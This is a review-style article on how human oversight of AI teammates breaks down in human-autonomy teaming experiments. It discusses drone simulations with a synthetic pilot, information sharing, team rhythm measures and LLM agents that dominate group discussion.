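# How human oversight breaks down in experiments with AI teammates

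## What these experiments are and what they count as oversight

Research on human-autonomy teaming studies how people and artificial agents work together on the same team. In its experiments, these teams fly simulated drones, cook soup in video games, search for disaster victims, diagnose patients and answer quiz questions. The literature is young. O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues (2022) found 76 empirical articles that met their definition of such a team in *Human–Autonomy Teaming: A Review and Analysis of the Empirical Literature*. Most of the 54 experiments that Hughes and Habli (2026) collected in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* are only a few years old.

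An AI teammate is an artificial agent that holds its own role in a team and whose work the human members depend on. A human-autonomy team, often called a "human-AI team" or "human-agent team", consists of at least one person and at least one AI teammate working interdependently. Oversight in such a team means noticing when an agent's work or action is wrong and correcting it in time. A person who spots a wrong invoice a week after the customer paid it has not overseen the agent that wrote it, because they noticed the error too late.

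### Teammates and ordinary automation

People have supervised machines for more than a century. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) uses two examples to show what is new about working with an AI teammate. In the first, a pilot uses an advanced autopilot, setting heading and altitude much as a passenger picks a floor in an elevator. In the second, an autonomous drone replaces the pilot's trusted wingman on a dangerous mission. Both machines make sophisticated decisions on which the pilot's life depends. But the autopilot performs a rigid function that the pilot can easily verify, while relying on the drone means giving up control and trusting it to help when needed.

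Lyons and colleagues admit that no clear technical line separates automation from an AI teammate, since both run algorithms, and they say the distinction depends on how people perceive the machine. A workable test is what the machine does in the team. Automation carries out a narrow, well-defined task within limits that a designer set beforehand. An AI teammate takes on a role, communicates with the others and has some authority over its own actions. Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration*, report a stricter view that a real team member must depend on the others both during the work and for its result. They add that developers have mostly designed such agents to perform one task independently, so the team achieves only the combined output of its members' separate work. Berretta and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming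 the human-centered way*, also ask for some social bonding.

Much of the published research would fail these tests. In the largest group in Hughes and Habli's review, 18 studies, one AI recommends an answer and one person makes the final decision, often about how to label an image. The person could do the whole task alone, and Hughes and Habli find it hard to explain how the AI is more than a tool. They calculate that 25 studies, or 46%, would drop out if the AI had to have unique capabilities and be seen as a teammate.

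The difference between an adviser and a teammate changes what oversight requires. An adviser's mistake does nothing until a person accepts it, whereas a teammate's mistake is already in the work and stays there unless somebody removes it. Experiments on advice therefore study people who have to stop and decide in every case, which makes oversight easier than it will be for most people who work beside an agent. The person also remains important as the machine improves. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) lists the "ironies of automation" among the lessons of automation research: the more advanced the automation, the more crucial the human contribution.

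### The oversight chain

Suppose three colleagues are planning a charity dinner in a shared document. One chairs the committee, one booked the hall, and one orders the food and sends the invitations. The document lists the hall's capacity as 120 standing and 80 seated. The chair asks an LLM agent (a system built on a large language model that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with tools) to shorten the text. The new version lists the capacity only as 120, omitting the seated limit. This is a silent defect because the sentence still reads well and no alarm or failed test reveals the error.

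For anyone to catch the error, information about the change first has to reach a person. The software notifies only the chair, and the agent's note reads "shortened for clarity", so the other two do not know that there is anything to look at. The person also needs an expectation, which comes from their mental model of the agent, a working idea of what it will do and where it errs. The chair thinks of this agent as a copy editor and so does not expect it to change the size of a hall. Then somebody has to check by opening the old version and reading the two side by side. Checking does not guarantee recognition, because a tired reader can notice the tidier sentence and miss the wrong number. Finally, someone has to intervene by restoring the 80 and telling the others before the invitations go out.

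If any one of these links fails, the error gets through. If *p*₁ to *p*₅ are the chances that each link holds, given that the earlier ones held, then the chance that one person catches the error is *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅. If each link holds nine times in ten, that chance is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the person misses about two errors in five.

Three such people, working independently, would all miss the same error only about 7% of the time (0.41³). But real colleagues are rarely independent. One missing notification leaves two of the three uninformed, and people who know that others are checking may put in less effort themselves, which psychologists call social loafing. A team can also split the chain among its members. In the example, the chair has the notification, the second colleague knows that the hall seats 80, and only the third can hold back the invitations, so 120 people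 turn up to dinner even though none of the three has been obviously careless.

Published experiments on human-AI teaming often don't report who could see the AI's output. In *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) read 86 papers in full and found that only 20 specified whether one person, the whole group or nobody could see it. From the other 66, a reader learns at most that an AI was present. This makes it difficult to tell a team that overlooked an error from one in which most members never had the chance to see it.

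### What has played the teammate

Experimenters have filled the artificial seat in several ways, and the choice limits what they can conclude.

Some experiments used a cognitive model, a program that imitates the steps of human perception, memory and decision. In the drone experiments at Arizona State University, one served as the pilot. Such a model acts on its own, and its makers can trace an odd message back to the rule that produced it. But it has no knowledge outside its task and handles loosely worded requests badly. When a team with a cognitive model does poorly, the reason may be something general about artificial teammates or a gap in that one program.

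In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden person plays the AI, so the researchers don't have to program one. The person usually follows a script with a restricted vocabulary, and the participants believe they are dealing with a machine. The great advantage for research on oversight is that the experimenter controls the failures. The "AI" can fail in the twelfth minute, in the same way for every team, and in ways that no existing system can yet produce. The method gives good evidence about how people treat a teammate they believe is artificial, but none about how often or in what ways real systems err, because the researchers wrote the errors. The person playing the AI also understands mistyped requests easily, and some of that competence is likely to show however strict the script is.

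Games are a popular alternative. Seventeen of the experiments in Hughes and Habli's review used commercial games, including the kitchen game *Overcooked* and the car-football game *Rocket League*. The most interesting partners in these games are learned agents, which learn how to play from practice rather than from written rules. Their habits can surprise even their makers, so a human partner has to work to predict them in every round, and there is a complete record of every move. Games mostly lack mistakes that go unnoticed while a colleague relies on the work, because a dropped onion or a missed ball loses points within seconds.

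Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) point out in *From testbeds to high-stakes work* that robots raise issues of space and physical safety. Robots suit the study of attention because a person can watch one move but has to look away from their own task to do so. *When robots reshape teams* (2026) cites evidence that people who trust robots less tend to monitor them more often and interfere with them more. It is doubtful how far this carries over to reading a contract or a computer program, because finding a wrong clause takes closer attention than seeing a robot drive into a wall.

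LLM agents come closest to the AI that people now encounter at work. Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams*, name two traits that set them apart from earlier technology: they converse in ordinary language, and they carry out whole workflows using external tools. They are hard to use in experiments because the same request can produce different work on different days, so two groups of participants may not face the same error unless the researcher plants it. Yurrita and colleagues called empirical work on human-LLM agent teams scarce and drew instead on 93 papers about people collaborating with language models more broadly. Anyone who wants to know how a group will supervise an LLM agent therefore has to rely a good deal on studies of drones, games and robots.

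### What researchers measure

Kargarnovin and colleagues reviewed 104 empirical studies from 2015 to 2025 and found that researchers examined performance most often, followed by trust, explainability and transparency, decision-making, and team processes. Oversight is not a separate category in that ranking, so readers have to infer it from measures that researchers chose for other purposes.

The most common measure is the team score, such as the number of targets photographed, victims rescued or images labelled correctly. It is a poor guide to oversight because, when the agent is good, it mostly measures the agent's performance. Suppose an agent drafts replies to customers and gets one in twenty wrong. One team sends every draft unread and clears 100 in an hour, of which 95 are right. A second team reads each draft and clears only 80 in an hour, but corrects three of the four errors among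 them, so 79 are right. The first team scores higher on correct replies per hour, even though it caught none of its five errors and the second team caught 75% of its own. A team that never checks can therefore look excellent until a case comes up where checking matters.

The detection rate is the share of the agent's errors that people caught, and it measures oversight directly. Researchers need to know where the errors are to calculate it, so they usually plant them. Someone who rejects everything detects every error, so the rate means little without a count of false alarms, which are correct pieces of work that the person rejected. Participants who see a planted error in every third item also soon learn to look for errors, and may catch a much larger share of them than they would with an agent that errs once a month.

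Process measures record how the team worked rather than its results, and many are based on communication logs. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 133 studies, describes measures of the number, frequency, type and content of messages, and in some studies their timing, including whether members delayed or withheld what they knew. Logs are good evidence of whether information reached anyone, which is the first step in oversight. But a person who noticed an error and kept quiet looks the same in a log as one who didn't notice it.

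One process measure, coordinated awareness of situation by teams (CAST), covers nearly the whole chain. Researchers use it to assess team situation awareness, which is a team's ability to notice an unexpected event and act together to overcome it. They put a "roadblock" in the team's way and observe whether the members get past it. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* (2026), a review that draws on aviation for its evidence about AI teammates, reports that human-autonomy teams score significantly lower on CAST than all-human teams, and attributes the difference to the artificial agents' lack of anticipation and coordination.

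Finally, questionnaires ask people how far they trust the agent, how hard they worked or how satisfied they were. Established scales exist for trust, but Wang and colleagues note that many proxies for it, such as satisfaction, have no widely accepted scale. The larger worry is that questionnaire answers cannot replace a record of who checked what. Stated trust does sometimes go with behaviour, as with people who monitor robots because they distrust them, but the link can disappear. Lyons and colleagues describe an experiment in which software proposed re-routing a drone. When participants could see the reason, they complied twice as often, and the earlier correlation between their trust and their compliance disappeared.

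### How many people, and for how long

Supervision at work is often a group affair that goes on for months. The typical experiment has one person in it.

Of the 54 studies in Hughes and Habli's review, 34 paired one human with one AI. Their table lists only 15 with more than one human in at least one condition, and none that put several people together with several AIs. A University of Michigan team found a similar pattern in the simulated environments that researchers use. Michigan Engineering's *A common language to describe and assess human-agent teams* (2025) reports that 58 of 103 such testbeds, drawn from 235 studies, had one human and one agent, and eight had many of both. Shi and colleagues counted 27 pairs and 23 teams of several human peers among their 86 papers, but they chose the papers for variety, so the counts don't show how common either arrangement is. They also found that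 the word "team" doesn't distinguish the two, since 14 of the 27 papers about pairs described their outcomes in terms such as teamwork or coordination.

A study of one person can show a great deal about expectation, checking and recognition, but not whether that person would have told a colleague or relied on one to do the checking.

The length of the experiments is harder to determine. Hughes and Habli label teams "long term" or "ad hoc", but the label refers to how long such a team would last if the task were a real job, not to how long the participants spent on it. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (2026) criticizes interaction research for often stopping at short, single-session experiments. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review, found only eleven works that observed people and AI beyond a single episode. An hour in a laboratory is long enough for an unfamiliar agent to confuse someone,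 but it is probably too short to build the trust that comes from months of correct work and leads a person to stop checking the agent's work.

A few experiments have lasted longer. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), 62 military cadets worked with an assistant for three months in command-and-control exercises, as part of a university-style course in strategic studies. Of these cadets, 41 were randomly assigned to a robot and 21 to a human who provided the same functional support.

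## Information that teammates do not send

In a team, a colleague often has the information that someone needs to catch an error. The colleague can push it (send it before anyone asks) or wait for others to pull it (ask for it). Pushing is harder for the sender, who has to work out what someone else needs and when. But pulling fails in the cases that matter most for oversight, because people don't ask about a change they have no reason to suspect. In the charity-dinner example, nobody would have thought to ask the agent whether it had deleted the hall's seated capacity.

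Two experiments with simulated drones at Arizona State University examined how pushing information (sending it unasked) and pulling it (asking for it) change in a three-member team when one member is artificial, or when the other two believe that one is. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) gives the fullest account of both. In one, the belief experiment, a person flew the drone, but the researchers told half of the teams that the pilot was a computer program. In the other, the pilot experiment, a program flew the drone in some teams and a novice or expert human pilot flew it in the rest.

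### The drone task

The team flies one drone and photographs targets on the ground. The navigator plans a route through named points, called waypoints, and knows which limits apply at each one. The pilot controls heading, altitude and airspeed, and the photographer sets the camera and takes the pictures. In both experiments, team members could communicate only by typed message.

The navigator, pilot and photographer have to exchange information in a set order at every target. The navigator first tells the pilot the next waypoint, its type, its speed and altitude limits, and how close the drone must come (the "effective radius"). The pilot and photographer then negotiate an altitude and airspeed that suit the camera. After taking the picture, the photographer tells the other two whether it is good, and the pilot can fly on. Cooke and colleagues call this sequence information-negotiation-feedback.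 Nobody can make up for a missing message by working harder at their own console. For example, a pilot who hasn't been told the next waypoint doesn't know where to fly.

The researchers turn the timing of the three steps into a coordination score, κ. If *I*, *N* and *F* are the moments of information, negotiation and feedback for one target, then

κ = (*F* − *I*) / (*F* − *N*)

Suppose the navigator sends the details at second 100, the pilot and photographer negotiate at second 160, and the photographer confirms the picture at second 220. Then κ is 120/60, or 2. If the navigator's details instead arrive at second 190, κ is 30/60, or 0.5. A value above 1 means the information came before the negotiation, as it should. A series of values shows whether the team keeps the same timing from target to target.

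Each mission lasted up to 40 minutes. A team began with 1,000 points and lost some for time members spent in a warning or alarm state, for missed targets and, most heavily, for taking good photographs slowly. A separate measure, target processing efficiency, also started at 1,000. It fell by one point for each second the drone spent inside a target's radius and by 200 for a bad or missed photo. Efficiency is a better guide than the mission score to whether the right information had arrived by the time the drone reached the target, because the mission score can be high just because somebody flies well.

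Asking for information is slow in this task. In a baseline study in the same laboratory, Cooke and colleagues found that recipients took an average of 10.5 seconds to open a typed message. A question and its answer therefore take about 21 seconds, even if both people type instantly. At 200 knots, the drone covers more than a nautical mile in that time, and the effective radius in the participants' sample messages was only five nautical miles. When someone sends the same information without being asked, the delay occurs only once, and usually while the drone is still some way off.

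### What people changed when they thought the pilot was a machine

Twenty teams of three strangers completed the belief experiment. In each team, a randomly chosen participant served as pilot from a separate room. The experimenters told the navigator and photographer in ten teams that the pilot was a person at another site, and in the other ten that the pilot was synthetic. All the pilots used ordinary English. After 90 minutes of training, each team flew five missions, with 11 or 12 targets in each of the first four and 20 in the last.

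Whether teammates believed the pilot was a remote human or a program made no difference to the mission score, which averaged just under 260 for the supposed human and 256 for the supposed program. But navigators and photographers who believed the pilot was a program agreed more strongly that it was a good team member and were keener to work with it again. By the last mission, their teams also reported a lower workload.

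Teammates of the supposedly synthetic pilot also seem to have tried harder to steer it. Members of these teams made 696 suggestions to one another, compared with 511 in the other teams, and the navigator or photographer made more than nine in ten of them. Cooke and colleagues infer that people felt a greater need to control a machine than a colleague. The evidence for this is thin, because the difference between the two groups' averages was not statistically significant (*p* = .45) and the pattern appeared mainly in particular missions. Teams that made more suggestions also did worse on their targets.

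Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2018), in *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors*, give a less favorable account of the belief experiment. Teams that believed the pilot was human planned more and had higher target processing efficiency. They connect the other teams' poorer results with "behavioral passiveness", meaning a lack of planning. A planning message in this task is about the next step, as when the pilot asks where the team will go after the current waypoint. People who think the pilot is a program may see little point in discussing the plan with it, and so lose the chance to discover that it has misunderstood the plan.

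The planning result is uncertain. The 2016 report also includes counts of planning messages, but it does not list planning among the behaviours with a significant effect. With ten teams in each group, ordinary choices about how to count and analyse messages can determine whether a difference is statistically significant.

An even earlier report, *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate* (Cooke and Myers, 2013), described preliminary observations that teams ignored the supposedly synthetic agent and wrote to it tersely. The complete data don't support the observation that teams ignored it. Teams with the supposedly synthetic pilot sent an average of 108.7 messages per mission and the other teams sent 101.6, a difference that could easily be chance. The messages may still have been terse, because the researchers counted each one regardless of its length. The totals also cover all three members,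 so the navigator and photographer may have written mostly to each other.

The deception may also not have fully worked. When the researchers asked afterwards whether participants had ever suspected a human pilot, 90% of the navigators and photographers in the "synthetic" teams said yes. Cooke and colleagues point out that the question was leading, so some participants may have guessed the truth only when they heard it. If many had doubts during the missions, the experiment probably understates the effect of believing that a teammate is a machine.

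The belief experiment has weaknesses, but it rules out a program's poor grasp of language as the cause of any change in how people planned or made suggestions. The pilot understood English as well as anyone else, so any such change came from people's expectations.

### A pilot that asked but did not volunteer

In the pilot experiment, 30 teams flew five missions each. Ten teams had a synthetic pilot that the Air Force Research Laboratory had built with ACT-R, a software framework for cognitive models. It was one of the largest such models, with about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. Another ten had a novice participant as pilot. In the last ten, a trained experimenter flew the drone and followed a script for coordinating the team, asking teammates for information early enough to use it and passing on what they needed.

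The program was a capable pilot when it didn't have to deal with people. Over 120 test runs with simple software partners, its individual score averaged 889, well above the human novices' average. With human teammates, the score fell to 608. Cooke and colleagues report these averages for the three types of team:

| Measure | Synthetic pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
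| Pilot's individual score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Target processing efficiency | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Questions about others' status, first mission | 5.5 | 14.2 | 17.9 |
| Questions about others' status, last mission | 5.8 | 7.4 | 12.7 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The expert's teams had better mission scores than both other groups, and the synthetic and novice teams' scores did not differ significantly (*p* = .18). The synthetic teams did significantly worse than the novice teams on target efficiency. If neither group had missed a photo, the 46-point difference would mean that the synthetic teams' drones stayed 46 seconds longer at each target.

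The experimenters also tested team situation awareness with roadblocks, such as a new target that appeared during the mission. *Team Coordination of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2019) treats anticipation as central to communication in this task, because members have to send teammates the information they need before being asked in order to get past a roadblock. The odds that an expert's team would overcome a roadblock were about four times those of a novice's team and seven times those of a synthetic team. The synthetic teams overcame fewer roadblocks than the novices' teams, but the difference was not reliable. Both groups also met fewer roadblocks than the expert's teams, because the drone's position triggered the roadblocks.

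Cooke and colleagues write that synthetic teams pulled information more than they pushed it. The counts in the table show the lack of pushing more clearly than the extra pulling. Synthetic teams sent the fewest status updates, but they also asked the fewest questions about one another's status. They did, however, have to repeat requests more often. Their habits hardly changed with experience, and they asked as many questions in the last mission as in the first. Novice teams roughly halved their questions over the same period, presumably because members had learned what the others needed and begun to send it unasked.

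*Can Autonomy be a Good Team Player?* (2019), a conference talk by Nancy Cooke, includes a chat log in which this pilot sent three messages in about ten minutes, only to request information it needed. The pilot asked once about a waypoint's radius and twice which waypoint came next. The navigator took 56 seconds to name the next waypoint the one time and 140 seconds the other. During those ten minutes the pilot did not tell the photographer its target altitude or confirm to the navigator that it had understood an instruction. If it had misread one, its teammates would have learned of the mistake only from how the drone flew.

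### What the equal mission scores are worth

McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* that synthetic teams performed as well as all-human novice teams on the mission as a whole. This is the experiment's most encouraging result, but there are three reasons to be careful with it.

The first is the sample size. With ten teams in each group, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 1.3 standard deviations. Given the spread that Cooke and colleagues report, that is roughly 125 points, nearly the whole gap between the novices and the expert. The experiment could easily have missed a difference of 60 or 70 points in either direction.

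The researchers also had no usable score for four of the synthetic teams' 50 missions, because the program had stopped interacting with its teammates, even when they wrote to it clearly and on time. The researchers replaced these scores with statistical estimates. This is reasonable for measuring how well the design works when the software runs, but for an organization deciding whether to rely on such an agent, the failures in 8% of missions are part of the result.

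Finally, the novices may have been an unusually easy group to match. The program couldn't process free-form English, so the researchers told participants to put everything about a waypoint into one message to the pilot, use plain sentences and avoid abbreviations. Bibyk, Blaha and Myers (2021), in *How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium*, point out that teams with human pilots received the same rules. They reanalysed the messages and found that navigators in all three conditions listed every restriction about 90% of the time, even when some didn't apply. In an earlier experiment where teams spoke freely, navigators did so only 40 to 50% of the time. Almost all the navigators who had the rules also gave speed, altitude and radius in the same order, probably the order of the example in their instructions.

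Teams normally work out such routines for themselves, and Bibyk and colleagues suspect that imposing one held the novices back. The novice teams in the pilot experiment did not improve over their first four missions. All-human teams in an earlier experiment, who also used text chat but without the rules, improved by about 37 points per mission. The researchers had rewritten the task software between the two experiments, so the rules may not be the whole explanation. Still, matching novices who have to write as if to a program is a rather low standard for a program to meet.

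### How the pilot's habits reached the humans

Cooke calls it "entrainment" when one member changes how the rest of a team communicates. The pilot is well placed to do this because it receives both the navigator's information and the photographer's requests.

The human teammates probably volunteer less information because the synthetic pilot volunteers none. A human pilot who reports "I am at 2500 feet now" informs the photographer and also shows that members of this team tell each other things. The photographer can then ask for a change before the drone arrives, and the navigator can see that it is time to send the next waypoint. The synthetic pilot gives no such cues, because it asks for what its own task requires but has no working picture of what the other two need or when. The navigator probably soon learns that the pilot will ask whenever it lacks something, and that waiting for the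 question is less trouble than anticipating it. Once the navigator waits, the photographer also hears less about where the drone is going, and the two humans end up sharing information on request even though they could have anticipated each other's needs.

The expert pilot, played by an experimenter, had the opposite effect on the team. The experimenter asked for each piece of information slightly before the drone needed it, which taught the others when to send it without explicit instruction. Only the expert's teams significantly improved their mission scores with practice, while the synthetic teams' scores fell between the first mission and the last. But the overall test of whether the three types of team developed differently was not significant (*p* = .17).

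The message counts are weaker evidence for this spread than they appear, because a team's total includes the pilot's own messages. A quiet pilot lowers the total even if nobody else changes. If each member of a novice team sent a third of its 19.3 updates, replacing the pilot with one that sent none would leave 12.9, which is below the 14.9 that synthetic teams averaged. The synthetic pilot's silence could therefore account for the entire drop. To show that the humans had changed, the researchers would need to compare only the navigators' and photographers' messages across the three conditions.

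Entrainment remains the most natural explanation for why synthetic teams failed to develop. Through entrainment, a single member who exchanges information at the right time may also be able to improve the whole team, an idea Cooke's group later used in a training method.

### Rigid and erratic teams

Message counts don't capture rhythm, since two teams can send the same number of updates, one in a fixed cycle and the other at random. To study rhythm, the Arizona State researchers used recurrence analysis, a family of methods for finding repetition in records made over time. *Multivariate Joint Recurrence Quantification Analysis* (Wallot and Mønster, 2023) extends recurrence analysis to detect coupling between systems with different numbers of components.

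The drone researchers divided each mission into minutes and noted, for each member, whether that person (or the program) had sent a message. Two minutes match if all three members did the same thing in both. If minute 1 matches minute 4, and minute 2 then matches minute 5, a sequence has repeated itself. On a grid that compares every minute with every other, such a run of matches appears as a diagonal line. Determinism (DET) is the share of all matches that belong to runs:

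DET = Σ *ℓP*(*ℓ*) for *ℓ* ≥ *ℓ*min, divided by Σ *ℓP*(*ℓ*) for *ℓ* ≥ 1

Here *P*(*ℓ*) is the number of diagonal lines with exactly *ℓ* matches, and *ℓ*min is the length of the shortest line that counts as a run, commonly two.

This example follows four imaginary teams over six minutes. Each minute is marked N if only the navigator wrote, P if only the pilot wrote, C (for "camera") if only the photographer wrote, or with a dash if nobody wrote.

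| Team | Minutes 1 to 6 | Matching pairs | Pairs in runs | DET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clockwork | N P C N P C | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Mixed | N P C N P N | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Erratic | N P C N C P | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Silent | – – – – – – | 15 | 14 | 93% |

In the mixed team, the navigator wrote in minutes 1, 4 and 6, which gives three matching pairs, and the pilot wrote in minutes 2 and 5, which gives one more. The match between minutes 1 and 4 is followed directly by the match between minutes 2 and 5, so these two form a line of length two. The other two matches are each a line of length one. DET is therefore 2/(2 + 2), or 50%.

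Determinism measures repetition, including repeated silence, so a high value does not show that a team is working well. In the published examples, the synthetic team had a determinism of 52%, compared with 47% for the expert team and 34% for the novice team. The synthetic team's value was high partly because of stretches when all three members had stopped writing.

*Team Coordination and Effectiveness in Human Autonomy Teaming* (2019) describes the synthetic teams as rigid, the novices as unstable and the expert's teams as "metastable": they had a pattern but could leave it. The expert's teams had the best performance and team situation awareness, so teams seem to do best with a moderate amount of stability.

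It makes sense that rigid and erratic teams both do worse than moderately regular ones. A rigid team keeps exchanging the same messages in the same rhythm when a new target appears, and whoever sees the target first isn't in the habit of interrupting. In an erratic team, nobody can tell when the next piece of information will arrive, so members have to keep asking for it or act without it. They also can't easily spot a missing message, because the timing is always irregular. In a moderately regular team, silence at the wrong moment is noticeable, which helps anyone trying to catch an error.

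This explanation is less well supported than it seems. The teams in the middle were also the ones with an expert pilot, so expertise alone could have produced both their rhythm and their scores. Nobody has shown that moving a novice team from 34% to 47% would help it. In the belief experiment, determinism did not differ reliably between the groups (*p* = .23).

In her talk, Cooke also reported another measure of stability, the Lyapunov exponent of the κ scores, which orders the teams differently. The exponent is negative if small disturbances in a team's timing die away and positive if they grow. The synthetic teams were again the most stable, but the expert teams, which performed best, did not differ from the novice teams. There is fairly good evidence that rigidity accompanied the synthetic pilot, but the idea that there is an ideal amount of regularity is, for now, mostly a hypothesis.

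### Sending more to an agent that people trust less

If people readily send information to colleagues they trust, the rate of unrequested messages might serve as a running measure of trust, without interrupting anyone with a questionnaire. In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, Bhatti, Demir and colleagues tested this idea in the same drone task by counting "anticipatory pushing", which means sending a teammate something because one expects them to need it.

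Sixty people in 30 teams served as navigators and photographers, and an experimenter played an AI pilot from a script. The pilot answered questions about its own role but never sent information without being asked. The first mission ran normally. In the next four, the researchers introduced failures in the displays, the communication links or the pilot. Participants rated their trust in each teammate after the first and fifth missions.

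People sent more unrequested information once things began to go wrong. The increase was significant from navigator to photographer, from photographer to navigator and from navigator to AI pilot, and it narrowly missed significance from photographer to AI pilot (*p* = .06). The navigator sent the most unrequested information to the pilot, more than passed between any other pair in either direction. But trust in the pilot fell over the same period.

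This is a serious problem for using pushing as a measure of trust. Bhatti and colleagues suggest that people were controlling the AI more closely because it had behaved abnormally, and perhaps saw it more as automation than as a teammate. The extra suggestions in the belief experiment, if the effect was real, fit the same explanation. People may send a colleague information because they are confident the colleague will use it well or because they want to prevent a mistake, and counting messages doesn't show which reason applies.

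The paper contradicts itself in places. Its abstract reports that pushing between humans and the AI decreased under failure, but the results section reports the increase described above. The discussion states that trust between the humans tended to rise, but the results show that navigators trusted photographers less after the failures. The normal mission also always came first, so the researchers can't separate the effect of the failures from the effect of several hours' practice. Because the pilot never volunteered anything, the study doesn't answer what may be the most useful question for designers, which is whether people would trust an agent more, or oversee it better, if it told them things unasked.

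### Language or anticipation

The program in the pilot experiment understood only some of what people wrote, and it did not model what they needed. Software has improved far more at understanding what people write than, as far as these experiments can show, at modeling what they need. Anyone applying the results to newer agents therefore has to decide which weakness caused which result.

The message rules clearly existed because the program handled language poorly, so any harm they did to the novices' progress had the same cause. Some of the repeated requests probably did too. The participants' instructions warned that the program was unlikely to recognize "haere" as the waypoint "H-area". They also warned that if a navigator split the details of the next waypoint over two messages and the photographer's altitude request for the current waypoint arrived in between, the program might apply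 that altitude to the wrong waypoint. An agent that handled language better would avoid most of these mistakes, and its teammates could write to it however they liked.

The lack of status updates has a different cause. The program could already write clear questions, so it could also have written a sentence about its altitude or next destination. It didn't send such updates because it didn't represent the photographer as someone waiting for them. Better comprehension would let such an agent answer more questions correctly, but people would still have to think of the questions.

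The expert's teams provide some evidence for this division. Their navigators and photographers wrote under the same restrictive rules, yet these teams had the highest scores, the most status updates and by far the best record with roadblocks. Restricted language evidently didn't prevent good coordination when the pilot knew what to ask for and when. But the experimenter also flew better than the program and understood everything the others wrote, so knowing what to ask for may not explain the whole difference.

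Either weakness could have caused the poorer target efficiency. A drone lingers at a target if the pilot misreads an altitude or if the pilot and photographer start negotiating too late. The humans' expectations may also have contributed to the shortfall in the pilot experiment, because teams in the belief experiment processed targets less efficiently when they only thought the pilot was synthetic. Any shortfall from this cause would remain even with a better program until people got used to it.

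To settle the matter, researchers would need to test four versions of the pilot, with good or poor language and with or without a model of its teammates' needs. Neither experiment included a fluent pilot that spoke only when spoken to. That combination is the one to worry about with LLM agents, because people can easily assume that a fluent agent would have mentioned anything important.

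## How an AI teammate changes what people say to each other

The program that flew the drone in Arizona wrote to its teammates only when it needed something. An LLM agent can take part in a whole discussion, and researchers have begun to study how this affects what the people say to each other.

That conversation matters to oversight because colleagues learn of each other's doubts through it. In the charity-dinner example, the colleague who booked the hall may half-remember that it seats fewer than 120. If they mention this, the chair can open the old version to check, but otherwise the chair has no reason to. Suppose two colleagues each have a 40% chance of noticing an error, independently, but only one of them can correct it. If the other never mentions the errors they notice, the pair corrects 40% of errors. The pair corrects 52% if the other mentions half of the errors they notice, and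 64% if they mention all of them. An agent that makes people talk less to each other can therefore weaken oversight even if everyone reads its work as carefully as before.

None of the main experiments on this subject counted how many of an AI's mistakes people found. Most of the researchers recorded only conversation and questionnaire answers, and one team also had people rate the finished work. Their results show whether colleagues are likely to share their doubts with each other, but not how many errors they miss.

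### A teammate that leads the discussion

Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, have run several group experiments with LLM teammates. In *Read the Room or Lead the Room*, Choi, Samadi and colleagues (2025) had 179 students work in teams by text chat. Thirty-seven teams had three students, and another 37 had two students and a GPT-4 agent. Each team had 20 minutes to rank 15 items salvaged from a crash, on the moon or in a cold wilderness, by their importance for survival. Everyone, including the agent, had a random nickname. The agent had instructions to be friendly and keep its messages short.

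The agent's messages were nearly three times as long as the students'. They also contained more of the language that people in charge tend to use. On a word-counting program's "clout" scale, the agent scored 76, its teammates 47 and the students in all-human teams 40. The agent set priorities, proposed ways to sort the items and repeatedly asked the others to agree. The students often answered with a few words of approval.

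Once students recognized the agent, they increasingly treated it as a "secretary", asking it to go over the list again, put their decisions in order and confirm that an item was important. This saves work, but the team then relies on the agent for its record. If the agent's summary misplaces an item, the students will notice only if they remember their own discussion. Choi and colleagues did not report whether this happened or how good the final rankings were, although the task has a fixed correct answer. They do print one exchange in which a student corrected the agent. The student had praised the team with the word "fire", the agent explained that fire cannot burn on the moon, and the student replied that it was an expression.

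Students who worked with the agent also used more social language than students in all-human teams, and Choi and colleagues infer that these students took on more social roles. But the analysis combined what students wrote to each other with what they wrote to the agent, so some of the difference may be politeness toward the agent.

*The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment from the same group, looked more directly at how people talk to each other. It compared 16 teams of two students and an AI with 17 teams of three students. The teams discussed a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue for 18 minutes by text chat. The AI, a lightweight Google model with a fixed personality, wrote the most but contributed the least new information. Students in its teams responded less to one another than students in all-human teams, and they reported a weaker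 sense of belonging and lower status. The difference appeared almost immediately. Students also felt less valued in teams where the AI dominated more.

This is the clearest evidence that a talkative agent can crowd out talk between people, but the design leaves other explanations open. Each student in an AI team had one classmate to answer, compared with two in an all-human team. The researchers used per-student measures to reduce this problem, but two people may still converse differently from three. The researchers didn't vary how much the AI wrote, so it may have dominated in teams whose students had little to say anyway. They also had no strong measure of decision quality, so the experiment doesn't show that less responsive students made worse decisions.

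Choi and colleagues found no significant drop in responsiveness in their larger experiment. Their measure counted responses to any teammate, so students who answered the agent instead of each other could have scored just as high.

Two other experiments are consistent with the 2026 comparison. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), people in human-AI teams spoke less often and more briefly than people in all-human teams, while the AI spoke more than its human teammates. The researchers suggest that the reduced communication may have contributed to lower performance. In *The New Social Image* (2026), participants often saw a highly competent and proactive AI as a boss who overshadowed the human team lead. People who see an AI this way may hesitate to question its work, as they might with a human boss.

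### Giving instructions instead of discussing

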